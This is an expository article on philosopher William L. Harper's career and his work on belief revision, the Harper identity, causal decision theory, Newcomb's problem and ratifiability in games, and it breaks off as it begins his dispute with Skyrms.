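# William L. Harper: His Career and His Work on Rational Choice and Newton's Method

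## Who is William Harper, and where did his work begin?

William Leonard Harper (born 6 January 1943 in Potsdam, New York) is a philosopher of science who taught at the University of Western Ontario, in London, Ontario, from 1970 to 2010. He became known for two pieces of work that seem to have little to do with each other. With Allan Gibbard he wrote a 1978 paper that helped to found causal decision theory, the view that an agent should judge an act by what it would bring about, not by what it is evidence for. His much later study of Isaac Newton's argument for universal gravity won a prize in 2014. His earliest work dealt with the more basic question of how a rational person can take back something she had accepted as certain.

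### Career

Harper began his studies at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, where a philosophy course in his second year impressed him so much that he changed his major and chose philosophy as a career, according to the Rotman Institute of Philosophy's profile *William L. Harper*. At the University of Rochester he studied probability and philosophy of science with Henry Kyburg, epistemology with Kyburg and Keith Lehrer, and Kant with Lewis White Beck. He completed his dissertation, *Counterfactuals and Representations of Rational Belief*, under Kyburg in 1974.

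By then he had been teaching at Western for four years. He became an associate professor with tenure in 1975 and a full professor in 1980. He retired as Professor Emeritus in 2010 and became a senior fellow of Western's Rotman Institute in 2011. He also held visiting professorships at Pittsburgh, Princeton and the California Institute of Technology. He was First Vice President of the Canadian Society for History and Philosophy of Science from 1999 to 2001 and its President from 2002 to 2005. He served twice on the governing board of the Philosophy of Science Association, and he represented the Association for Symbolic Logic at the American Association for the Advancement of Science from 1982 to 1988. The American Philosophical Society's *2014 Patrick Suppes Prize in Philosophy of Science* (April 2014) describes him as Professor Emeritus at Western.

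The asteroid 15849 Billharper is named after Harper. The Spacewatch survey discovered it at Kitt Peak on 18 December 1995, according to the Royal Astronomical Society of Canada's *Asteroid (15849) Billharper*. The Rotman Institute of Philosophy also dates the naming to 1995, but it almost certainly came in the 2000s, because the accompanying biographical note mentions his presidency of 2002 to 2005.

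Harper edited several books, and their subjects reflect his interests fairly well. In 1975 he edited a collection on philosophical logic and linguistic semantics with Donald Hockney and B. Freed. A three-volume set on the foundations of probability and statistics, edited with Clifford Hooker, followed in 1976. *Ifs* (1980), edited with Robert Stalnaker and Glenn Pearce, collected work on conditionals. He and Brian Skyrms edited two volumes on causation in 1988. In 2007 he and Gregory Wheeler edited *Probability and Inference*, essays in honour of Kyburg, his former supervisor.

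Harper's work on Kant also goes back to Rochester. Kant held that space and time are forms the mind brings to experience. He also held that the objects we perceive in space are real and open to anyone's inspection, a view known as his empirical realism. Harper wrote on how geometry gives a perceiver knowledge of shaped objects in a shared three-dimensional space, and on the Second Analogy, the part of the *Critique of Pure Reason* in which Kant defends the principle of causation. *Kant on Causality, Freedom, and Objectivity* (1984), which he edited with Ralf Meerbote, contains eight papers from two conferences in honour of Beck, according to PhilPeople's *William L. Harper*. Harper made his most distinctive claim in a 1995 paper on Kant, Riemann and Reichenbach. He argued that when we establish a geometrical truth by drawing or handling a figure, Kant's account warrants that truth only at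 the scales and tolerances our senses can manage. This leaves room for Bernhard Riemann's more general geometry to extend Kant's view, though many readers have thought it refutes that view.

### The trouble with being certain

Orthodox Bayesians, in the tradition of Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, describe a rational agent by her credences and her utilities. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, measured as a probability from 0 to 1. A utility measures how much she values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

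E(a) = U(a, A₁) × P(A₁) + U(a, A₂) × P(A₂) + …

Here A₁, A₂ and so on are the ways the world might be, exactly one of which is true. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and pays $3 if it rains, and the agent's credence in rain is 0.4. Buying has an expected value of 0.4 × $2 − 0.6 × $1, or 20 cents, so she should buy.

Ramsey also saw how to work in reverse and measure a person's credence from her choices. She is offered a choice between a prize if A is true and the same prize if a fair device lands on one of m out of n outcomes. If m is adjusted until she has no preference between the two offers, her credence in A is about m/n.

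The formula for E(a) assumes that the act makes no difference to the probabilities of the A's. Harper adopted that restriction in *Rational Belief Change, Popper Functions and Counterfactuals* (1975), and remarked in a note that he did not think the existing treatments of cases where the act does make a difference were "entirely adequate". His 1978 paper with Gibbard is about those cases.

Two more notions complete the kit. A counterfactual is a proposition of the form "if A were the case, B would be the case". A conditional probability, written P(B|A), is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true, and the textbook definition makes it a ratio:

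P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Harper used a betting argument to defend conditionalization, the rule by which a Bayesian agent who learns only A changes her credence in B to her old P(B|A). Once she has accepted A, the possibilities still open to her are exactly the old ones in which A holds. A plain bet on B therefore now pays the same as an earlier bet on B that would have been called off if A turned out false. If she prices those two bets differently, an opponent can sell her a combination of bets that loses money whatever happens.

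The problem is that conditionalization gives an agent no way to give up a proposition once she has learned it. After she learns A, her credence in A is 1. Suppose she then learns C. If her credence in C was positive, P(A|C) is still 1, because her credence in not-A is 0 and conditionalizing on C can't raise it. If her credence in C was 0, P(A|C) is undefined, because the ratio that defines it has zero in its denominator.

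Suppose Ann glances into a room and accepts that the lamp is on the table and the vase is not. A friend then calls to say that the vase is on the table after all, a proposition to which Ann had given credence 0. On the standard theory, her new credence about the lamp would be 0/0, which is undefined.

One solution is strict coherence, the view that only what is true in every possible world should get credence 1. On this view, Ann was merely very confident. Richard Jeffrey had supplied a rule for learning without certainty. If experience changes Ann's credence in A to a new value below 1, her new credence in B is the average of P(B|A) and P(B|not-A), weighted by her new credences in A and not-A. Harper's first article, written with Kyburg in 1968, answered the philosopher Isaac Levi's attack on this rule.

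Defenders of strict coherence often ask people who claim certainty whether they would risk $1,000 on it for no gain, then raise the stake until they hesitate. Harper replied with Ramsey's measuring device. Given a choice between receiving $1,000 if his hand was really there on the page and receiving $1,000 unless the device landed on an unlucky outcome, he would choose the hand, however rare the unlucky outcome. Neither test settles much, since each relies on what somebody reports he would choose, and Harper did not claim otherwise. He also conceded that Jeffrey's approach handles learning better than ordinary conditionalization does, because it leaves every change of mind open to correction. He looked elsewhere because the notion of an accepted body of evidence seemed to him too useful to give up.

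### Popper functions and the Ramsey test

Karl Popper had published axioms for probability that start from P(B|A) and never define it as a ratio. Harper used this version:

- 0 ≤ P(B|A) ≤ P(A|A) = 1.
- If P(A|B) and P(B|A) are both 1, then P(C|A) = P(C|B).
- P(not-B|A) = 1 − P(B|A), unless P(C|A) = 1 for every C.
- P(A and B|C) = P(A|C) × P(B|A and C).
- P(A and B|C) ≤ P(B|C).

Popper also required that P not take the same value everywhere. The plain probability of A is its probability given a tautology. If C is a tautology, the fourth axiom becomes P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). When P(A) is positive, dividing by it gives the familiar ratio. When P(A) is 0, the equation becomes 0 = 0 × P(B|A), which any value of P(B|A) satisfies, so P(B|A) can carry information that the plain probabilities of A and of A and B don't determine.

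Ann can therefore have a credence of 0 that the vase is on the table and still have definite credences on the supposition that it is. On that supposition, she might still be certain of the lamp and be 0.7 confident that someone brought the vase in after she looked. When the friend rings, those become her new credences.

Harper read P(B|A) as the credence in B that an agent should have after the smallest revision of her beliefs that lets her accept A. His main constraint on "smallest" was that she give up nothing she already accepts unless she has to. So if A is compatible with everything she accepts, she only adds A. Adapting a theorem of Stalnaker's, he proved that conditional beliefs obey Popper's axioms if they meet this constraint and cannot be exploited by a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The proof does not determine what Ann should give up when A conflicts with what she accepts.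 Harper offered no general rule for that, and the figure of 0.7 is a further fact about Ann.

A harder limit is that a Popper function provides for only one correction. It gives Ann's new credences once she accepts that the vase is on the table, but not her new credences conditional on whatever she has now ruled out, so it can't tell her how to respond to a second surprise. To address this, Harper turned to conditionals and to an idea of Ramsey's, in a form he credited to Stalnaker. According to this Ramsey test, one should accept "if A were the case, B would be the case" exactly when the smallest revision needed to accept A also requires accepting B. Ann accepts "if the vase were on the table, the lamp would be there too" because she would still believe the lamp was there after learning about the vase.

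Such conditionals can also be treated as propositions, with credences like any others. The conditionals Ann is certain of given C then list what she would accept if she learned C and then A. A background probability function supplies the credences between 0 and 1, and the procedure can be repeated for any number of surprises. Harper argued that the logic of these conditionals is exactly David Lewis's basic logic of counterfactuals, which Lewis had built from comparisons between possible worlds without mentioning belief.

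The construction did not work as it stood. Before the paper went to press, Stalnaker sent Harper a letter proving that the models collapse. If an agent learns something to which she had given positive credence, and it rules out B, then in Harper's models she must treat B as absurd from then on, so that everything, including not-B, has probability 1 given B. This prevents the second correction that the construction was meant to allow. Harper acknowledged the problem in a note added in proof, withdrew the theorem meant to supply richer models, and proposed a repair in which the proposition a conditional expresses varies with what the agent currently accepts. The bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *William L. Harper* lists both Stalnaker's letter and Harper's response in the first of the 1976 probability volumes.

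Stalnaker had proposed that the probability of "if A, then B" always equals P(B|A), but Lewis showed that this allows at most four different probability values in Stalnaker's system. Harper kept the link only at certainty, so that the conditional has probability 1 exactly when P(B|A) is 1. Below 1, the two probabilities can differ, and Harper and Gibbard based a theory of choice on that difference in their 1978 paper.

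### The Harper identity

The idea of Harper's that other logicians use most is a small definition from the same project, which Peter Gärdenfors called the Harper identity. The logician Oliver Schulte, in *How do the Harper and Levi Identities Constrain Belief Change?*, credits it to Harper's *Rational Conceptual Change* (1977). That paper extended Harper's account of belief revision to changes in an agent's conceptual framework, roughly the propositions she would hold on to whatever she supposed. Citations give the paper dates from 1975 to 1977, but it comes from the Philosophy of Science Association's 1976 meeting, and the association published it in 1977.

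The definition concerns giving up a belief without putting anything in its place. To give up A, keep whatever your present beliefs share with the beliefs you would hold on learning not-A. If K is the set of everything the agent believes, with all its logical consequences, then

K contracted by A = K ∩ (K revised by not-A)

In an example adapted from Schulte, Ann believes that the lamp is on the table and the vase is not. She wants to stop believing the part about the vase, so that the question is open again. If she had learned that the vase was on the table, she would have believed that both the lamp and the vase were there. Her actual beliefs and those hypothetical ones share only the lamp and its consequences, so she keeps her belief about the lamp and has no view on the vase. If revising by not-A (here, that the vase is on the table) already changes her beliefs as little as possible, then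 this overlap is the most she can keep while taking not-A seriously.

Levi had proposed the reverse construction, in which a person accepts A by first giving up not-A and then adding A. In Ann's case, adding the vase to her reduced beliefs gives lamp and vase, the revision the example started from. The two definitions fit together in this way only under certain conditions, and one of them, called recovery, has caused most of the argument. Recovery requires that someone who gives up A and then adds it back regains everything she believed before. Schulte proved that, given mild assumptions about logic, a way of giving up beliefs comes from the Harper identity if and only if it satisfies recovery.

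Recovery follows because, for any q in K, both K and K revised by not-A contain "either not-A or q". K contains it because q entails it, and the revised set contains it because not-A entails it. The disjunction is therefore in the overlap and survives the contraction, so adding A back restores q.

Sometimes q should not return. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells him the book is a novel, so he gives up the belief that she had a child at all. Then a reliable source tells him that she did have a child. By recovery, he must now believe again that she had both a son and a daughter. These beliefs return because he kept others such as "either she had no child or she had a son", which he had no reason to believe except the novel.

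This is a real problem for the Harper identity, though one could answer that the friend's news discredits the book as well as the claim about the child, so the reader must give up more than one proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the search for a plausible alternative as still open. Under severe withdrawal, the best-known operation that avoids recovery, any two beliefs that are not logical truths are linked, so that at least one of them cannot be given up without losing the other. If a scholar could stop believing that her car is outside and still believe that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, she could not also give up the belief about Shakespeare and keep the one about her car. The encyclopedia also credits Harper's 1977 work with a lasting influence on the field. The field's dominant theory, the AGM model of Carlos Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and David Makinson (1985),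 includes recovery among its basic postulates.

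## What did Harper and Allan Gibbard contribute to causal decision theory?

Lewis's proof separated the probability of a conditional from the conditional probability, and Stalnaker found a use for the difference. In a letter of 21 May 1972, which he later published as *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), he suggested that someone deciding what to do should weight outcomes by the probabilities of conditionals:

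u(A) = P(if I did A, S₁ would follow) × u(S₁) + P(if I did A, S₂ would follow) × u(S₂) + …

Here S₁, S₂ and so on are the possible outcomes of act A, exactly one of which will occur. Stalnaker avoided P(S|A) because an act can be a sign of a good outcome without helping to produce it. He wrote that "only an ostrich" would count that as a reason for the act, since the agent would change the evidence but not the facts.

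His example was a man deciding whether to smoke, who thinks two explanations of the link between smoking and cancer equally likely. The first is that a genetic disposition to cancer goes together with a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. The second is that smoking causes cancer. The man can't find out independently whether he has the temperament.

To illustrate the proposal with invented figures, suppose 25% of smokers get cancer and 5% of non-smokers do. The conditional probabilities then differ by 20 percentage points on either explanation. Abstaining would lower the man's risk by 20 points if smoking is the cause, but not at all if the genetic explanation is right. He gives each explanation a credence of one half, so "if I smoked, I would get cancer" is only 10 points more probable for him than "if I didn't smoke, I would get cancer". He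 still has a reason not to smoke, but it is half as strong as the raw statistics suggest. Stalnaker added that the causal and non-causal parts of a correlation may also have opposite signs. They might even cancel, so that an act the agent believes to be effective is not evidence for the outcome.

### From the letter to the paper

Harper was at the 1972 meeting in Montreal where Lewis presented his proof and Stalnaker responded. He got to know Gibbard while visiting Pittsburgh in 1974–75. In *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice* (2022), Harper recalls that Gibbard was staying at his house during a conference on decision theory in the spring of 1975. When Harper raised Lewis's proof and Stalnaker's response at a talk by Richard Jeffrey, Anatol Rapoport offered to rearrange the programme to include a session on them. Harper went home and told Gibbard, and their discussion led to a draft for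 a joint presentation. Harper writes that Gibbard, who completed the later draft of the paper, "deserves far more of the credit" for it.

In an October 2015 interview, which Adler and Weymark published as *Allan Gibbard* (2021), Gibbard says that the idea he and Harper were developing was mostly Stalnaker's, and that they put the acknowledgment too far down in the footnotes. They had thought they were writing about a proposal of Jeffrey's, with Stalnaker's unpublished idea as background. Gibbard and Harper's working paper, *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, is dated January 1976, and the published version appeared in the conference proceedings in 1978.

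The letter and the paper were finally published in *Ifs*, the letter on pages 151 and 152 and the paper starting on page 153. The publisher's copyright date is 1980, although many citations give 1981. Stalnaker, one of Harper's co-editors on the volume, was the source of the paper's central idea but not a co-author.

### Two kinds of expected utility

Gibbard and Harper began from the thought that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. They wrote "if I did A, O would happen" as A □→ O. Let D(O) be the desirability of an outcome O, described fully enough to settle everything the agent cares about. An act then has two expected utilities:

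V(A) = P(O₁|A) × D(O₁) + P(O₂|A) × D(O₂) + …

U(A) = P(A □→ O₁) × D(O₁) + P(A □→ O₂) × D(O₂) + …

V measures how much an agent would welcome the news that she was going to do A. Jeffrey had built his decision theory on V, and the view that an agent should maximize it is now called evidential decision theory. U measures how well the agent expects A to serve her ends. V and U can differ only if doing A is evidence about which counterfactuals are true. Gibbard and Harper argued that when they differ, the agent should choose according to U.

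J. Dmitri Gallow says in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* (2024) that later writers supplied the name "causal decision theory". Gibbard likes to speak of "instrumental" expected utility.

The distinction also cleared up an old question about dominance, the principle that one should choose an act that does better than its rivals in every state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an example of the principle failing. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he should not study. His reasoning fails because studying affects whether he passes. Dominance is safe only when the states are independent of the act, and "independent" could mean either that the act is no evidence about the state or that it has no influence on it. Savage's theory required independence,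 but the decision theorists Gibbard asked were split about evenly on which kind Savage had meant. For someone who maximizes U, dominance is safe as long as the act has no influence on the state.

### Newcomb's problem

In most everyday choices, it makes no difference whether one maximizes U or V. The standard exception is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all this, and that he is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make.

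If money is all she cares about, the evidential values are

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

so evidential theory recommends one box by a wide margin. The predictor need not even be good. With these prizes, one box has the higher V as soon as his accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

For U, let q be her credence that the million is in the box. Her choice can't affect what the predictor has already done, so q is also her credence that the million would be there if she took one box, and her credence that it would be there if she took both. This gives

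U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. Stalnaker had reached the same verdict in his letter, where he added that after taking both boxes, the agent should bet that the million is not there, because her choice is good evidence that it isn't. If she had taken one box, she should have bet that the million was there. That gives her no reason to regret her choice, since a different one would have changed the fair odds but not the contents of the box.

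Still, Gibbard and Harper accepted that people who take one box usually end up rich and people who take both usually don't. In a passage that Lewis quotes in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), they concluded that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". The averages of $900,000 and $101,000 compare people in different situations, since nine in ten one-boxers face a full box and nine in ten two-boxers an empty one. Two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers in the same situation, with $1,001,000 against $1,000,000 when the box is full and $1,000 against nothing when it is empty.

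This is a good answer for anyone who already thinks that the contents of the box should be held fixed. Lewis, a two-boxer, admitted that it can't persuade anyone else. He imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave a million dollars for whoever makes the choice with the lower V. If taking one box had the lower V, then taking it would be strong evidence of a million, which would give it the higher V. The same contradiction arises if taking both has the lower V. If the two were tied, he would leave nothing, and taking both would be worth $1,000 more, so they would not be tied. No such predictor is possible. A predictor therefore can't openly reward choices that are irrational by the one-boxer's own standard. The one-boxer can consistently deny that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

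As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a causal theorist can agree that someone who expects to meet such a predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand, because the disposition will influence the prediction even though the later act won't.

In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells tried to show that the second kind of expected utility was unnecessary. The predictor presumably relied on the agent's beliefs and desires, which also produce her choice. If she knows what they are, she learns nothing more about the prediction from her choice, and V also recommends two boxes. This works for an agent who knows her own mind well enough, but a theory of rational choice should also be able to advise one who doesn't. Stalnaker's smoker is a counterexample to the general claim, because Stalnaker stipulated that the man has no independent way of finding out whether he has the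 telltale temperament.

### Can counterfactuals do the job?

The soundness of the formula for U depends on the counterfactuals in it, and critics challenged these immediately. Hunter and Richter (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Paradox*, disputed the truth values and probabilities that Gibbard and Harper had assigned to the counterfactuals, and concluded that the method does not adequately represent rational choice.

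One difficulty is that English counterfactuals are ambiguous. Suppose someone faced a perfect predictor, took both boxes and got $1,000. It seems true that if she had taken only the opaque box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would be a millionaire. It also seems true that if she had taken only the opaque box, it would still have been empty and she would have got nothing. Gibbard and Harper need the second reading, but people often use the first, as when a man who insists on eight hours' sleep says that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten.

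*Two-boxing is irrational*, a later attack on causal theory, does not press this objection. It concedes that Gibbard and Harper can simply stipulate which reading of the counterfactuals they mean. The usual stipulation is to hold fixed everything except the act and whatever the act influences. That preserves the verdict on Newcomb's problem, but one must already know what the act influences before one can evaluate the counterfactual. This would be a serious flaw in an analysis of causation but is tolerable in a rule of choice, though it means the counterfactuals contribute less to the theory than the 1978 paper suggested. Kevin Dorst goes further in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, arguing that theorists drawn to Gibbard and Harper's approach must either accept something much closer to evidential theory or stop explaining causal theory by counterfactuals.

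Chance raises a different problem for the formula, which assumes that each act has a definite outcome that would follow from it. Gallow describes someone who can pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. There may be no fact about how the coin would have landed had she taken the bet. In that case, "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both untrue, and she should give each a credence of 0. U(bet) would then be 0, so the formula would rate a terrible bet as no worse than declining it.

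The repair is to ask what the chances would be if she took the bet. Heads and tails would each have a chance of one half, so the bet is worth −$99.50. Lewis developed a version of causal theory along these lines. Brian Skyrms developed another, in which the agent works out the act's expected utility given each hypothesis K about the factors outside her influence, then averages the results, weighted by her credences in the K's. The theories agree wherever the assumptions of the simpler formula hold. Harper later accepted this approach. In his 2022 chapter he says that philosophers and linguists still dispute the truth conditions of counterfactuals, and he endorses Skyrms's argument that conditional chances are enough for causal decision theory, without the dispute being settled.

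### Causal or counterfactual?

The philosopher Brian Hedden favors the 1978 formula but objects to calling it causal. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), he argued that evaluating an act by what would happen if one did it is different from, and better than, evaluating it by what it would cause.

In one of his cases, you want a window broken, and somebody else's rock is already about to break it. If you make the effort to throw your own rock, it will knock the other one aside and break the window. There is no point in throwing, even though your throw would cause the breaking, because the window would break anyway. In another case, you enjoy walks for their own sake. A walk does not cause itself, so a theory that counted only an act's effects would seem to miss the whole value of going.

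Gallow replied that causal decision theory is concerned with influence, and that its proponents had never meant to count only effects. Whether you throw has no influence on whether the window breaks. As for the walk, the theory assigns value to complete outcomes, which include the act. Suppose a walk and a slice of cake at dinner are each worth 2, and there is an even chance of cake whatever you do. Then walking is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3, and staying at home is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. Gallow seems right about both cases.

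Hedden's remaining case is harder. Let Q be the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail that you take bet A. Bet A costs $10 and bet B costs $1, and each pays $11 if Q is true. If you are nearly certain that the laws are deterministic, you expect to gain $1 if you take A and to lose $1 if you take B. Yet B is $9 better than A whether or not Q is true. Hedden argued that causal theory treats Q as outside your control and so recommends B, which looks absurd.

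Gallow answered that Lewis's theory can't hold Q fixed in this way, since it is impossible to take B while Q is true. The theory's recommendation depends on what else would have been different had you chosen differently. If the distant past would have differed slightly, A would always pay off and the theory recommends A. Some think instead that the past would have been the same and a tiny violation of the actual laws would have occurred. On that view, if you are going to take B, taking A would have lost you $10. Let p be your credence that A would pay off. U(A) is then p × $1 − (1 − p) × $10, which is better than a certain loss of $1 only if p is above 9/11. The formula therefore recommends B to someone who starts out undecided, even though she is nearly certain that people who take B lose and people who take A win.

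This problem applies to Gibbard and Harper's formula as much as to any theory called "causal". McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, also treats determinism as a problem for the classic counterfactual version. Sandgren and Williamson, in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, defend counterfactual deliberation by separating the counterfactuals that matter to a decision from those that don't. The argument between Hedden and Gallow is otherwise largely about labels, since, as Gallow points out, Hedden prefers the theory that Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper proposed.

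### Entangled particles

Harper returned to the dispute with evidential theory late in his career. Arif Ahmed, a defender of evidential theory, had argued in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), and in a paper with Adam Caulton, that quantum entanglement counts against causal theory.

A simplified bet shows the difficulty. A source sends two entangled particles to two distant detectors, one to each. Each detector has three settings and flashes red or green. The colours always match when the settings are the same, but match in only a quarter of runs when the settings differ. You choose two different settings and can buy a ticket for 90 cents that pays $3 if the colours match. The ticket pays 75 cents on average, so an evidential theorist declines it.

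Suppose a causal theorist believes that neither detector's setting affects the other detector, and that on each run there is a fact about what each would flash at each setting. Because the colours always match at the same setting, both detectors must have the same list of three colours, such as red, red, green. With only two colours available, at least two entries on the list are the same. Her credences that the colours would match, for the three pairs of different settings, must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of these credences is one third or more. She values the ticket for that pair at $1 or more, so she buys it, and over many runs she loses money.

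Adam Koberinski, Lucas Dunlap and Harper replied in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?* (online 2017, print 2019). They argued that these experiments are not Newcomb problems, and that a causal theorist should take every lawlike correlation into account, even if it has no causal explanation. She will then expect a match a quarter of the time and decline the ticket, as the evidential theorist does. They held that this is true on any interpretation of quantum mechanics.

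The reply fits Harper's later preference for conditional chances, which give the figure of one quarter without any list of colours. It fits the 1978 formula less well, because that formula assumes a definite outcome for every act. It also gives a one-boxer reason to ask why the predictor's record in Newcomb's problem is not a correlation worth acting on too. A causal theorist can answer that, once the contents of the box are held fixed, the agent learns nothing more about her winnings from the predictor's record, whereas no list of colours fixed at the source, independently of the settings, could explain away the quantum correlation in this way.

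## How did Harper apply causal decision theory to games and unstable choices?

In Newcomb's problem, someone who knows she is about to take both boxes still has reason to take them. The 1978 paper also gave a case where neither option is stable in this way. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says, "I'm coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard supplied the example, a story he had heard from his mother as a child.

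To turn the story into a decision problem, Gibbard and Harper supposed that Death works from an appointment book, made up weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in. He can't change the book, but his choice of a city is strong evidence that the book names it. So whether he is about to stay in Damascus or leave for Aleppo, he should think he would be safer in the other city.

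### Ratifiability

Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability seemed well suited to such cases. An act is ratifiable if it looks at least as good as every alternative on the assumption that one will do it. Skyrms (1990) reports in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that examples like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that his evidential theory sometimes led to bad choices, and that he introduced ratifiability to deal with these examples within his own system.

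Harper thought the idea worked better in causal theory. Let U_X(X') be the value that X' has for an agent who assumes that she will do X:

U_X(X') = P(X' □→ B₁|X) × U(X', B₁) + P(X' □→ B₂|X) × U(X', B₂) + …

The B's are the events that, together with the act, determine the outcome. X is ratifiable if U_X(X) ≥ U_X(X') for every alternative X'. To compare X with an alternative X', the agent first assumes that she will do X and updates her credences about what the predictor has done. She then holds those credences fixed while she asks what would happen if she did X' instead.

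Suppose the man in Damascus values dying at −100 and a reprieve at 0. Assuming he stays, staying is worth about −100 and leaving about 0, so staying is not ratifiable. Leaving is not ratifiable either, because the values are reversed if we assume he leaves.

Harper's *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (1986) made ratifiability a condition of rational choice. An agent should discard her unratifiable options and choose the one with the highest causal expected utility from the rest. Harper gave the man in Damascus a ratifiable option by letting him toss a coin to decide whether to stay or leave. Game theorists call a plan to choose at random, with fixed chances, a mixed strategy. Harper assumed that Death can predict that the man will toss the coin but not how it will land. If the man then thinks Death equally likely to be in either city, staying, leaving and tossing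 are all worth −50. Tossing is ratifiable because neither alternative is better.

Harper also considered a version in which the man's mother lives in Damascus and a visit is worth 5. Under evidential theory, he should now stay, since −95 is better than −100. Harper replied that a fair coin is still best, because it guarantees an expected value of −47.5 wherever Death goes. He added that a man deliberating without a coin would again get stuck at a probability of one half, but this is a slip. If the man's credence that Death will be in Damascus matches his credence that he will stay, the two cities are tied when both credences are 0.525.

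The proposal gets a harder test from a shell game of Skyrms's. A very good predictor puts money under three shells:

| Prediction | Shell 1 | Shell 2 | Shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $100 |
| Shell 3 | $0 | $200 | $20 |

Someone who picks shell 2 has evidence that she should have picked shell 3, and vice versa. Only shell 1 is ratifiable, and it pays ten cents. Harper again proposed randomizing. If the agent takes shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3, and thinks the predictor has foreseen these choices with those same probabilities, each of the two shells has an expected value of about $73. That mixture is also ratifiable, and far better than shell 1.

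This depends on being able to randomize. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, considered agents who can't, perhaps because the predictor penalizes randomizing heavily. Under Harper's rule, the agent in the shell game should then take the ten cents, but the man in Damascus gets no recommendation. Harper had called cases with no ratifiable option "genuinely pathological" and was content for causal theory to make no recommendation in them. Weirich thought some choices in these cases were plainly rational. If neither of two options is ratifiable, he thought the agent should take the one that has the better outcome when the predictor foresees it. That option's being unratifiable is no objection, in his view, because the other is unratifiable too.

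Weirich also doubted Harper's way of choosing between several ratifiable options. Suppose a predictor pays 1 if he foresees A and the agent does A, 2 if he foresees B and she does B, and nothing otherwise. Both acts are ratifiable, and B is clearly better. But if her credence that he foresaw A is still above 2/3 just before she chooses, she should do A under Harper's rule. Weirich objected that those credences are out of date once she decides. He seems right, at least for an agent who can think as fast as he assumes, because she would see that settling on B will make B worth 2.

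### Why solutions of games should be equilibria

In a game, the other player takes the predictor's place. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, had argued indirectly that the solution of a game must be an equilibrium. If a theory told each player what to do, and both players knew the theory, each could work out the other's strategy. A player whose prescribed strategy was not a best reply would then have reason to abandon it, so the theory could not be right.

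The argument looks circular to a causal theorist, because it lets a player reason from her own choice to her opponent's, although her choice has no influence on his. She needs this evidential link to work out what he will do, but must then hold his choice fixed when she compares her options. Harper used ratifiability to separate these two steps. In a game from his 1986 paper, the first player gets 3 or 0 from her first strategy and 10 or 2 from her second, depending on whether her opponent plays left or right. His best reply is left to her first strategy and right to her second. If she is sure he will foresee her choice, evidential theory recommends the first strategy, since 3 is more than 2. Yet the second gives her more whatever he does, and in the only equilibrium she plays it and he plays right.

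Harper defended the reconstructed argument in *Decisions, Games and Equilibrium Solutions* (1989) and summarized it in *Dynamic Deliberation* (1993). A player tests a strategy X by assuming that she will play it and that her opponent will make some best reply. X passes if it is ratifiable under some set of credences that fits these assumptions. In a two-player game where the players know only the table of payoffs, the strategies that pass are exactly those that belong to some equilibrium. If X passes, her credences about her opponent amount to a mixture of his best replies to X. That mixture is also a best reply to X, and X is a best reply to it, so the two form an equilibrium. Conversely, if X belongs to an equilibrium, she can assume that her opponent will play his strategy from that equilibrium, and X passes.

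The argument shows that if a game has a solution both players can work out, that solution is an equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee that such a solution exists. Gibbard pressed a further difficulty about mixed equilibria in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, a reply to Edward McClennen. Often the only equilibrium requires each player to randomize among acts with particular probabilities. At that equilibrium, all the acts a player might randomize over, and all lotteries among them, have the same expected utility. Game theory recommends one of these lotteries, but the player has no reason based on expected utility to prefer it. Under Harper's rule, the recommended lottery is ratifiable and the others are not, but Gibbard doubted that this was enough reason to choose it.

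### The dispute with Skyrms

Skyrms got from choices to games by a different route. He and Harper had worked closely together. Their two 1988 volumes, *Causation, Chance, and Credence* and *Causation in Decision, Belief Change, and Statistics*, came out of a 1985 conference at Irvine. Harper criticized Skyrms's 1990 book, *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, at the Philosophy of Science Association's 1992 meeting.

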